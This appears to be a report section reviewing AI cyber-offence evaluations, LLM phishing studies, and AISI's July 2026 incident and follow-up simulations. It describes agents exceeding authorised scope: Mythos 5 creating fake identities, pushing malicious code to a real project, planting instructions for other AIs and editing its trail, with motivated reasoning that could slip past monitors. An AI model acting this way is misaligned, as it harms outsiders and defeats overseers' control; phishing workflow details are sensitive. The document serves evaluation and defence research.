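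AISI also had to turn off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well on simulated machines. The set includes Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets from the rest of the system. Many attacks on company networks rely on stolen credentials, so this may have removed a useful barrier. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Many real companies are two months behind on updates, but a well-run company with secrets to protect should install them sooner.

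Other differences from a real company could have helped or hindered the agents. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on for logins and security. It also has no employees to deceive and lacks a real company's forgotten servers and old accounts, which often give attackers a way in. A larger, messier network might take longer to search but offer more weaknesses.

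AISI ran these tests with misuse filters off, as in its other capability tests. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but it noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results.

### The missing defenders

The most common objection to range results is that nobody is defending the network. AISI itself raised this objection about The Last Ones, which had no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

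The objection is serious because mistakes have worse consequences when defenders can detect them. In an undefended range, an agent can try ten passwords, crash a service and start again. At a company with an alert security team, any of those actions might lead someone to disconnect the machine and change the passwords. The agent can't undo an alert by retrying. By the same arithmetic as before, if each of 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting the staff, the agent has only a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed.

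Zero Energy answers part of this objection, because its defences follow many of the practices that experts recommend and its endpoint protection reacts automatically to suspicious behaviour. It is therefore no longer reasonable to say that models succeed only on networks that testers have deliberately left open. But Zero Energy has no security operations centre, the team that watches a company's network for intruders, so no person or AI system would have tried to remove an agent that set off an alert.

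Slow attacks also give defenders more time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to complete the range, which is long enough for staff to investigate an alert if they noticed it promptly. Its fastest run took just over five hours, short enough to start and finish in one night.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents are still weak at avoiding detection, the skill that matters most against an active security team. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, up from 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. A company that watches its network closely may therefore be much safer than the Zero Energy results alone suggest, though nobody has published a comparable test with a security team in place.

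Many organisations do not monitor their networks closely enough to benefit from this. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which human testers from the US government's cybersecurity agency attacked two critical infrastructure organisations with permission. The testers gained control of the central account system at both, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate how common such failures are, but they show that real networks, not just test networks, can lack an effective defender.

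AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. To look for weaknesses in its own cloud platform, it instead had the models work on a staging copy with the same detection systems and defences as the live version. AISI says that every model it used found something worth fixing, and that the multi-step attacks involved skills similar to those its ranges test. Using a copy of a real system avoids having to guess what a realistic defence looks like, but the results apply only to that system.

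Until such tests become common, the risk depends heavily on the target. A typical run costs $168, so a criminal with an unfiltered model of this quality could afford several attempts that well-monitored companies detect before finding a company where nobody responds.

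## Phishing: researching a target and writing the message

Zero Energy has no employees to deceive, so researchers can't use it to test phishing. They have to send deceptive messages to people instead. These tests are smaller and slower than tests on software, and researchers can't simply rerun them when a new model comes out.

### The stages of a phishing test

A complete test has five stages, and an AI system can carry out all of them or only some:

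1. Gather: the system searches the web for public information about the recipient, such as a staff page.
2. Profile: a model condenses what it found into a short description of the person.
3. Write: a model uses the profile to compose a message.
4. Send: each recipient gets a message with a link unique to them.
5. Measure: a server records which links people open. The links lead to a harmless page, which usually explains the study.

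The main result is the click-through rate, the share of recipients who press the link. The rate is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on who the recipients are, so the better studies also send generic messages and messages written by people for comparison.

### Consent and debriefing

People who know that a phishing email is coming are more careful, so researchers usually don't tell participants everything about a study beforehand. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) recruited volunteers from universities for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They didn't mention phishing or say that they would track clicks. A university ethics board approved the deception, and the team told participants the full purpose afterwards.

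The largest experiment, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, was part of a German university's mandatory security training. The researchers didn't ask the staff for consent, and nobody could opt out. The staff council, the administration and the data protection officers approved the plan. The researchers announced the training a week before the first emails and debriefed everyone a week after the last. They read every email before sending it and removed four. They recorded clicks anonymously so that the employer could not punish anyone for clicking. As a result, nobody could withdraw their data later, which the team acknowledges was a real ethical drawback.

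A third option is to fully inform participants and show them the emails in a survey instead of sending them. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked workers what they would do if they received simulated phishing emails. Some emails named the worker's real colleagues and projects, and the researchers did not want to send such messages to actual workplaces.

These choices affect the results. Volunteers who have agreed to receive emails about their field probably click more than strangers would, while staff who have just been warned probably click less.

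### What a click shows

A click is an imperfect measure of harm. Opening a link on an up-to-date computer often does no damage by itself. The victim usually has to do something else, such as enter a password or make a payment, and some people become suspicious before they do.

Heiding and colleagues did not measure what happened after a click, and found no credible estimate of how often clicks lead to losses. Their economic analysis instead used figures from online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. If phishing clicks led to losses at the same rates, a message with a 54% click-through rate would succeed against about 1.3% of recipients (0.54 × 0.0235), with a range of 0.3% to 4.3%. Nobody knows whether the comparison holds, so the true figure could be outside this range.

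Click-through rates also don't measure how many people report a message. One prompt report can let a security team delete the email from every other inbox, so two messages with equal rates may do very different amounts of damage.

As with repeated attempts at a hacking task, sending more messages can make up for a low success rate. If recipients act independently, ten emails with a 4% click-through rate have a 34% chance of getting at least one click (1 − 0.96^10), and ten with a 10% rate have a 65% chance. With 50 emails, the chances rise to 87% and over 99%. A better message therefore helps most when the attacker has few targets, or when most clicks gain the attacker nothing.

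### The study with 101 volunteers

Heiding and colleagues randomly assigned 101 people, mostly students and researchers, to four groups. The first group got a generic message adapted from real spam. The second got a message that the researchers, acting as the human experts, wrote using established principles of persuasion. The third got emails produced entirely by an AI tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to research each person and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the email. The fourth got emails from the same tool that the researchers had checked and, where they saw a need, changed.

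| Message | Group size | Clicked | Click-through rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 26 | 3 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated | 26 | 14 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | 25 | 14 | 56% | 37–73% |

The group sizes can be calculated from the paper's exact percentages, although one passage in the paper swaps the sizes of the last two groups. Each interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result.

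The study gives good evidence that the automated emails worked better than the generic one, since the low end of their confidence interval is above the high end for the generic message. The evidence that AI performed "on par" with human experts is much weaker. The two rates are almost identical, but with about 25 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 28 percentage points in either direction, so the true rate for AI could be well below or well above that of the experts. The researchers chose the sample size to detect large differences, and it is too small to establish that two methods are equally good.

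The expert group is also a questionable benchmark. Everyone in it got the same message, which the researchers had designed to appeal to academics in any field, whereas the AI wrote a new email for each person. The study therefore compared emails tailored by AI with one good message written by humans. A mistake also made the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails cover much more text than intended. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%). With so few recipients, that difference could easily be due to chance, and a few more or fewer clicks would change the group's 54% click rate considerably.

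Human help made no measurable difference to how well the automated emails worked. The researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails they checked, usually by only a word or two, and corrected the background research for 8%.

The team judged 88% of the AI's profiles accurate and sufficiently detailed. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described someone else. Finding the right person was easier than it would be for many attackers, because the volunteers had told the team where they worked or studied and in what field. About 40% of the people in the two AI groups said the personal details had made them trust the message, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the generic group.

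The researchers took about 34 minutes per person when they did the same work by hand for four people. Automation saved much of that time and cost about four cents per email. They estimate that AI can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. That estimate depends on the marketing figures and on an assumed gain of $136 per victim, and it leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money. Under the same model, an attacker would have to target between about 2,800 and 46,000 people to recover the cost of building the tool. It is plausible that AI makes phishing more profitable, because labour was the main cost of spear phishing, but the size of the estimated increase is little more than a guess.

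### The experiment with 7,741 university staff

Czybik and colleagues tested nearly all their recipients at work, without recruiting them first. Their system started with only an email address. It searched the web for the address, read the first five results, wrote a profile, chose one of several invented senders and composed an email. The researchers used only models small enough to run on their own hardware, partly to protect staff data and partly to imitate an attacker who wants to hide their activity from AI companies.

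For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalized emails by hand, with five minutes of research and two of writing for each. Two generic emails, one written by people and one by GPT-4o, each went to more than 2,000 staff.

| Message | Delivered | Clicked | Published click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
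| Personalized, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalized, written by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The published rate for personalized AI emails is a share of emails sent, while the other rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the rate for personalized AI emails is 10.4%, which makes little difference to the comparison.

The human's emails did much better than the AI's. Even with only 99 delivered, the margin of error (roughly 17% to 34%) is well above 10%. At least for small models, this contradicts the idea that AI had already caught up with skilled people. The volunteer study used a stronger model to write its emails and compared them with one shared human message, so both results may be right.

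The gap between 54% and 10% for automated emails probably has other causes. The volunteers had signed up to receive emails relevant to their work, while the university staff had just been told to expect phishing and had trained to recognize it. Neither figure predicts what would happen at a particular company.

The AI's advantage was cost. Generating all 4,010 profiles and emails took about 50 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $120, or 3 cents per email. At a 10% click-through rate, each click cost about 30 cents. The researcher spent nearly 12 hours on 100 emails, or about half an hour per click.

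### Where the multipliers 2.74 and 2.4 come from

Reports of this experiment give two multipliers, and one of them has two meanings.

According to the paper, personalization raised the click-through rate by a factor of 2.74, from 3.9% for all generic emails (144 clicks from 3,653) to 10.8% for all personalized ones (354 clicks from 3,276). The personalized emails include 99 written by hand, so this factor doesn't measure AI's effect alone.

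In the paper, the human's personalized emails beat the AI's by a factor of 2.4 (24.2% / 10.0%). However, BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, uses 2.4 for the advantage of personalized AI emails over generic ones. That matches the AI's 10.0% divided by the 4.1% for the generic email written by people, which also rounds to 2.4.

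Both comparisons with generic emails probably overstate the effect of personalization. About half the staff had no public information linked to their addresses, so they could receive only generic emails, and they clicked on those less often than their colleagues did. A fairer comparison includes only staff with public information. The researchers randomly chose 600 of them to receive generic emails, and recipients clicked on 32 of the 547 that were delivered (5.9%). The 10.4% rate for personalized AI emails is about 1.8 times as high.

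That is still a substantial effect, too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. Some of it may come from the subject matter, since the generic emails were about a password and a staff survey, while most of the personalized ones were about academic work.

Other features of the study could have made the rates lower than in a real attack. Larger models might have written better emails, and an earlier field experiment that Czybik and colleagues cite found that people click more when they haven't been warned.

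### More information does not always help

The researchers were surprised to find that people with long profiles were the least likely to click through from personalized AI emails. They divided recipients into three groups by profile length, and the click-through rate was 12.7% for those with short profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for those with long profiles.

Czybik and colleagues compared the profiles with the emails and found that the models paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details when they had more material. This vagueness may explain why fewer people clicked. People with a large public presence may also be more used to unsolicited invitations. They clicked slightly less on the generic emails too, but there were too few clicks to tell whether that difference was real.

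The survey by Francia and colleagues tested how the level of detail in a phishing email affects the response. They asked 180 US workers about their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight emails for each worker, at four levels of detail. The lowest level mentioned only the workplace, and the highest added a colleague and a shared project. The odds that a worker would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each level, so they roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest (1.28^3 = 2.1). The average rating for how convincing the emails were rose by only 2.4 points per level on a 100-point scale.

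The workers' comments show why the effect was modest. Details that matched their normal routine made an email more believable, but wrong or vague details, or ones a colleague would not have put in an email, made it look like phishing. The workers knew that every email was simulated phishing, so their answers are better evidence about which details seem convincing than about how many people would click at work.

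### Older volunteers and chatbot emails

Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (2025) describes a test on older people, who lose a lot of money to online fraud. Reporters had chatbots write several dozen phishing emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work. The chatbots mostly refused openly malicious requests at first, but the reporters had little trouble getting them to comply.

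The academic account is *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* by Heiding and Lermen (2025). They sent the emails to 108 volunteers in California who had agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour. Clicking the link immediately opened a page explaining the test. Twelve people clicked, or 11%, the figure in most reports.

Each person got up to three emails, however, so the rate per email was much lower, at 12 of 268, or 4.5%. Reuters cites a per-email rate of 5.8% from the security company Proofpoint, for mock phishing emails that Proofpoint's clients sent to their employees. The chatbots' emails therefore did no better than these training emails, although the recipients were very different.

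The study shows that widely available chatbots could write emails that deceived some older people, even people who knew they were in a study about email. It can't show that AI made the messages more effective, because no group received human-written or generic emails. The numbers are also too small to rank the chatbots. Emails from Meta AI got 8 of the 12 clicks, but they made up about a third of all the emails sent.

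### A vendor's figures

In *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025*, Hoxhunt (2025), a company that sells phishing training, reports that AI was 31% less effective than the company's own human specialists in 2023, 10% less effective in November 2024 and 24% more effective in March 2025.

These are relative differences between small numbers. In March 2025, 2.78% of recipients clicked on the AI's emails and 2.25% clicked on those written by humans, a difference of about 5 people in 1,000. The 2023 rates were 2.9% for AI and 4.2% for humans. The AI's rate fell slightly between 2023 and 2025, and AI moved ahead only because the rate for human-written emails fell by almost half. Users may have become more careful, which would have held down both rates, but the published figures don't separate this effect from changes in the quality of the emails.

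Hoxhunt also changed its method. In 2023 it tested emails written from a single prompt, and later it used a specialized agent that it kept refining. One of the agent's tasks was to improve attacks that humans had already written, so some of its success may be due to the human writers. Hoxhunt sent 70,000 of the agent's emails in each of the later rounds, a far larger sample than academic studies usually have. But it sells the agent it was testing and has not published enough detail for outsiders to check the comparison. The figures are consistent with AI having roughly caught up with professional writers of mock phishing by 2025.

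### Building the website behind the link

*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026) tested whether coding agents could copy a real site for use in phishing, and whether they would. The paper reports 200 code bases, from five prompts given to each of 40 agents, but its results table lists only 37 models.

To measure ability, the researchers first checked whether each site worked, meaning that it ran without errors or repairs. They then compared a screenshot with the original, pixel by pixel, and scaled the scores so that the closest copy got 100% and the least similar got 0%.

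Nine of the 37 listed models produced a working site every time, and 16 never produced one. The working sites were often poor copies. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on all five prompts but scored about 20% for similarity. Only OpenAI's models made close copies, and GPT-5.2-Codex performed best overall, with five working sites and a similarity score of 92%.

Some of the models that failed might have succeeded with different software. Most of the models that did well came built into the programming software used in the test, while many of the others had trouble creating files or running commands in it. The similarity score is also crude, because moving a login box slightly can change many pixels without making the page less convincing to a person.

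Two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3, refused. According to the paper's methods section, no model refused, but the results section describes both refusals and shows that these models used almost no tokens. The prompts gave a legitimate-sounding purpose, so the low refusal rate doesn't show how the models would respond to someone who openly asked for help with a crime. The paper also raises the possibility that some models recognized the danger and deliberately did poor work.

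Nobody visited the copied sites, so the study doesn't show how many people they would have deceived. It is also unclear how much this ability would help criminals, who can already get ready-made phishing kits. *PhishGen* (2026), a newer study of website generation, cites an analysis in which 90% of kits shared at least 90% of their code with another kit. AI may help most with sites that no kit covers, such as a small company's login page.

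### How well models detect phishing

Heiding and colleagues also tested how well models detect phishing and spam. They gave 363 phishing or spam emails and 18 legitimate ones to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and asked them to rate how suspicious each one was out of 100. Any email that scored at least 50 counted as detected.

Claude detected 97.25% of the malicious emails and raised no false alarms. It detected all 51 AI-written emails from the experiment with volunteers, while GPT-4o detected only 15% of them. Detection depends heavily on the model, so the 97.25% figure doesn't describe AI detection in general.

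The result for Claude has two weaknesses. The team's own tool wrote 301 of the malicious emails from the same instructions, so they probably had a lot in common. Also, the emails Claude missed, about 10 in total, all came from the more varied set of 53 ordinary phishing messages, of which it detected 81%.

The small number of legitimate emails is a bigger problem. Claude raised no false alarms in 18 emails, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%. False alarms add up here, as they do in searches for software flaws. The researchers cite a figure of 1% for the share of emails that are phishing. At that share, if the false-alarm rate were 5%, Claude would flag about five legitimate emails for every phishing email it caught. A useful test would need thousands of legitimate emails.

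Ordinary filters may miss these emails. The German university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 phishing emails in the field experiment. The researchers had put their server on the filter's list of approved senders to make sure the emails arrived, so the click-through rates don't depend on this result. They note that the filter could have caught the campaign by looking for reused sender names. Claude's stated reason for suspicion was often the sender's address, too, which suggests that checking who sent a message may work better than judging how it is written.

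### The age of the models tested

None of these studies tested a model from late 2026. Heiding and colleagues used models from 2024 in a paper published online in February 2026 and in the journal's June issue. Francia and colleagues still used GPT-4o in a paper dated September 2026. The field experiment used small models such as Llama 3.2 and Phi-4, and the chatbot emails for older people date from 2025. The website study used the newest models, which were current around the beginning of 2026. By contrast, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network in November 2026.

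There is some evidence that better models write better phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their AI-written emails from 2024 needed no changes, compared with 25% in a similar study the year before. In a small trial with consenting participants, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than their local models. Their human writer, working from the same public information as the AI, got more than twice as many clicks per email.

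A current model could plausibly close much of that gap, but no published field test shows whether one has. Each email already costs only three or four cents, so a lower price would matter little to most attackers. Newer models are more likely to change how many people respond and what happens after they do. These experiments counted clicks on individual emails and did not test whether a model could keep up the deception once someone wrote back.

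## Fake identities and the deception of real people

The phishing tools in the last section wrote profiles, which describe real targets. A persona is an invented person whom the attacker pretends to be. For example, a fraudster might learn that a retired teacher is interested in local history (the profile) and write to her as Daniel, an invented archivist (the persona). Besides an accurate profile, the fraudster needs a believable and consistent persona, because the teacher may look Daniel up or ask him something an archivist would know.

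A fake persona is easier to maintain for one message than for a long exchange. In the German university experiment, the AI chose an invented sender and wrote one email, and its work ended there whether or not the recipient clicked. If the deception continues after the target replies, the attacker has to remember what the persona said earlier, respond to doubts, and perhaps invent a colleague to vouch for the persona.

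Few controlled studies have tested AI personas in long conversations, and related work often measures something else. In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech. A system that admits to being an AI can't maintain a fake human identity for long, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a persona deceives anyone. AISI has also developed a way to measure how much text-based models can assist criminals in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, but it doesn't measure the effect on victims.

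There is more evidence on whether agents invent personas without being told to. Most of it comes from a cyber test in July 2026 that went wrong, and from simulations that AISI built afterwards.

### AISI's tests of 25–28 July 2026

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models across the two, for 122 runs in total. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag, according to OpenAI (2026). Their instructions listed the networks they were allowed to attack and named several systems they were not. AISI had switched off the misuse filters and deliberately allowed internet access, so that agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's.

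In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the authorised scope. AISI calls these actions "unsanctioned".

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1. According to a summary reproduced by Willison (2026) in a blog post quoting AISI's technical report, the agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words related to the exercise. It found a real, unrelated software project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the test. The agent then attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or code they trust and install.

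Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but a maintainer has to approve it. The agent proposed malicious code under an invented identity and created a second identity to endorse it. It also emailed the project's two maintainers under made-up names. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the first identity denied it and the second claimed to have checked the code and found nothing wrong. The first then thanked the second for its independent verification. The agent had planned the timing of these posts so that the two identities would look unconnected.

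A maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused it. The agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Willison's timeline of the run covers 34.5 hours, so the deception was sustained, although it failed.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but some incidents came close to causing it. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and ran it to see what it did, using an isolated environment built for dangerous code. The agent briefly gained access to that person's system. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

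Mythos 5 sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It also planted instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might follow them. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

Two of the 19 actions came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, opened accounts with outside services, and made a server holding exploit files reachable from the internet. OpenAI reports that the server did not work as intended and that there is no evidence any outside system contacted it. OpenAI doesn't mention any attempt by the model to deceive a person.

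On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. At the time, AISI was relying on general security monitoring and was not monitoring the agents' behaviour as they worked.

### How often it happened

Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5 and the other two came from one GPT-5.6 Sol run, so the other nine of the ten runs must have been Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that figure. The confidence intervals in the table assume that the runs were independent.

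| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 1–15% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

Counting actions would be misleading. Mythos 5 took 17 in 43 runs, or 0.4 per run, but AISI says that they arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. A single decision to attack can lead an agent to create an account, use it to propose malicious code and then defend the code.

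The runs weren't fully independent either, because some agents used what others had left online. This also affects the comparison between the two models, since one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved another company's token. If the runs had been independent and the two models equally prone to this behaviour, a split as uneven as 9 of 43 against 1 of 35 would happen only about 2% of the time, so the true chance is probably higher. But the difference is probably real, because Mythos 5 also attacked far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's later simulations, where runs could not affect each other.

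### Why the agents went out of scope

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of their persistence in trying to solve the range. When one route failed, they looked for another.

The task was also hard, and a mistake in AISI's prompt made it harder in a number of runs, leading the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. This only partly explains the agents' behavior, because they did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

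AISI also hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet or prohibited social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). It says such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. The omission matters less because the instructions did list the permitted targets, which did not include a stranger's software project. A human penetration tester given the same list would be expected to leave the stranger alone.

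Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach real people, but not why some did. AISI found no unsanctioned actions in the other 112 runs.

### Whether the agent took its targets for real people

If Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for a character in the exercise, it made a serious error, but a less worrying one than knowingly deceiving a stranger. During the run it called its targets "personas", as if AISI had invented them. In August, AISI said the evidence was mixed and that it couldn't tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

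Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They summarised the run, as the scaffold does in long attacks, up to just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They then removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

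With each version of the summary, the researchers let the model continue the task and, separately, asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test. As the model worked on the task, an AI tool simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet.

Once given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

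Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued the attack after saying, when asked, that it would harm a real person. This result depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their behaviour: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. It cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files too. It argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be simulated, but this assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Sometimes it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Mythos 5 was released in June 2026.

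The researchers catalogued 15 types of invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes should sometimes favour the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore think the model was probably engaging in a form of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task. They suspect that training rewarded this habit, but they couldn't check because they lacked the necessary details of Anthropic's training.

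This is good evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 made an innocent mistake and would have stopped with more information, but weaker evidence about what the model believed in July. The researchers had to rely on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The follow-up runs also began with an attack already under way, so they don't show that the model would start one after reading 16 clarifications. The maintainer in these runs really was simulated, so a model that noticed this would have had a valid reason to think no one would be harmed.

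Motivated reasoning also makes this behaviour harder to catch. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitoring system would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

### Simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI next tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would behave similarly. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it ran these tests before the model's public release and simulated every action so that no real person could be affected.

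In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write 100 scenarios in which the agent faces a difficult hacking challenge with a list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. A second model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the result of each command and played anyone the agent contacted. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with the misuse filters off.

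In a typical severe case, GPT-6 Astra noticed that part of the target system shared its name with a real open-source project and decided to put malicious code into that project. Nothing in the instructions suggested attacking an outside project. The model created false identities, sometimes made harmless contributions before the malicious one, and in some cases used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

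GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their time limit while the agent was still trying to set up an account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra out of scope in early tests. In 82% of runs of these scenarios, it asked the operator for permission to take a specific action. It always got the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. The two older models never asked for permission. GPT-6 Astra's habit of asking might prevent some attacks if a person were there to read the requests and refuse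 them.

The researchers also ran the same ten scenarios with one sentence added to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). This suggests that a clearer rule could have prevented some, though probably not all, of the behaviour in July.

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported results for eight models on the 100 scenarios. They also recorded the main reason each model gave in its reasoning for not going through with an attack.

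| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
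| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

AISI designed the scenarios to provoke attacks on outsiders, and each one begins after the legitimate routes seem to have failed. These percentages therefore do not predict how often the models would attack outsiders in ordinary use, or even in ordinary cyber tests.

Models can score low for reasons other than restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but usually because the attack looked impractical, so it might try where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%. It reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with a higher limit.

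The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the test was about their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from models recognizing the test.

The main difficulty in interpreting GPT-6 Astra's result is that the model stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. It was right, and it may have attacked more readily because it thought nobody could be hurt. If so, the 32% figure overstates how often it would attack on the real internet. However, Souly and colleagues found that it often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and that it sometimes attacked targets it had called probably real. Some of its evidence was also wrong, such as when it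 called a 64-character string fake because it had counted only 63 characters. The attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real.

OpenAI reports that in its own alignment tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI found the reverse for only one kind of violation, in scenarios written to bring it out. The two results are compatible because a model can improve on average and still get worse in a particular situation.

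None of these simulations shows how well an AI persona would deceive a person, because an AI model played the maintainers and decided whether to accept the code. The July incident involved real people, but it was one main attempt against one project, and the maintainer refused the code.

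## When tests reached real systems, and how scope is now set

In its July tests, AISI gave the agents internet access. In three other incidents, which came to light the same month, the instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access.

A test's scope depends on both what the agent's instructions permit and what its environment lets it do. If an agent is told that every system it can reach is a practice target, but one belongs to someone outside the test, it could break into that real system while following its instructions. The same could happen if the instructions never said which systems were targets. In either case, a careful agent might notice signs that the system is real and stop.

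### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs and three organisations, and the earliest was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact at first had not noticed the break-ins.

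All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, the company behind FrontierCyber. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise with a fictional story. In its instructions, Anthropic described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because the two companies had misunderstood each other. The instructions also didn't limit where the model could look for the flag.

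Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, isn't comparable with the 10 in 122 that AISI found in its own tests, because Anthropic's total covers many kinds of test. Anthropic hasn't said how many of those runs used the three faulty scenarios, where the rate could be much higher.

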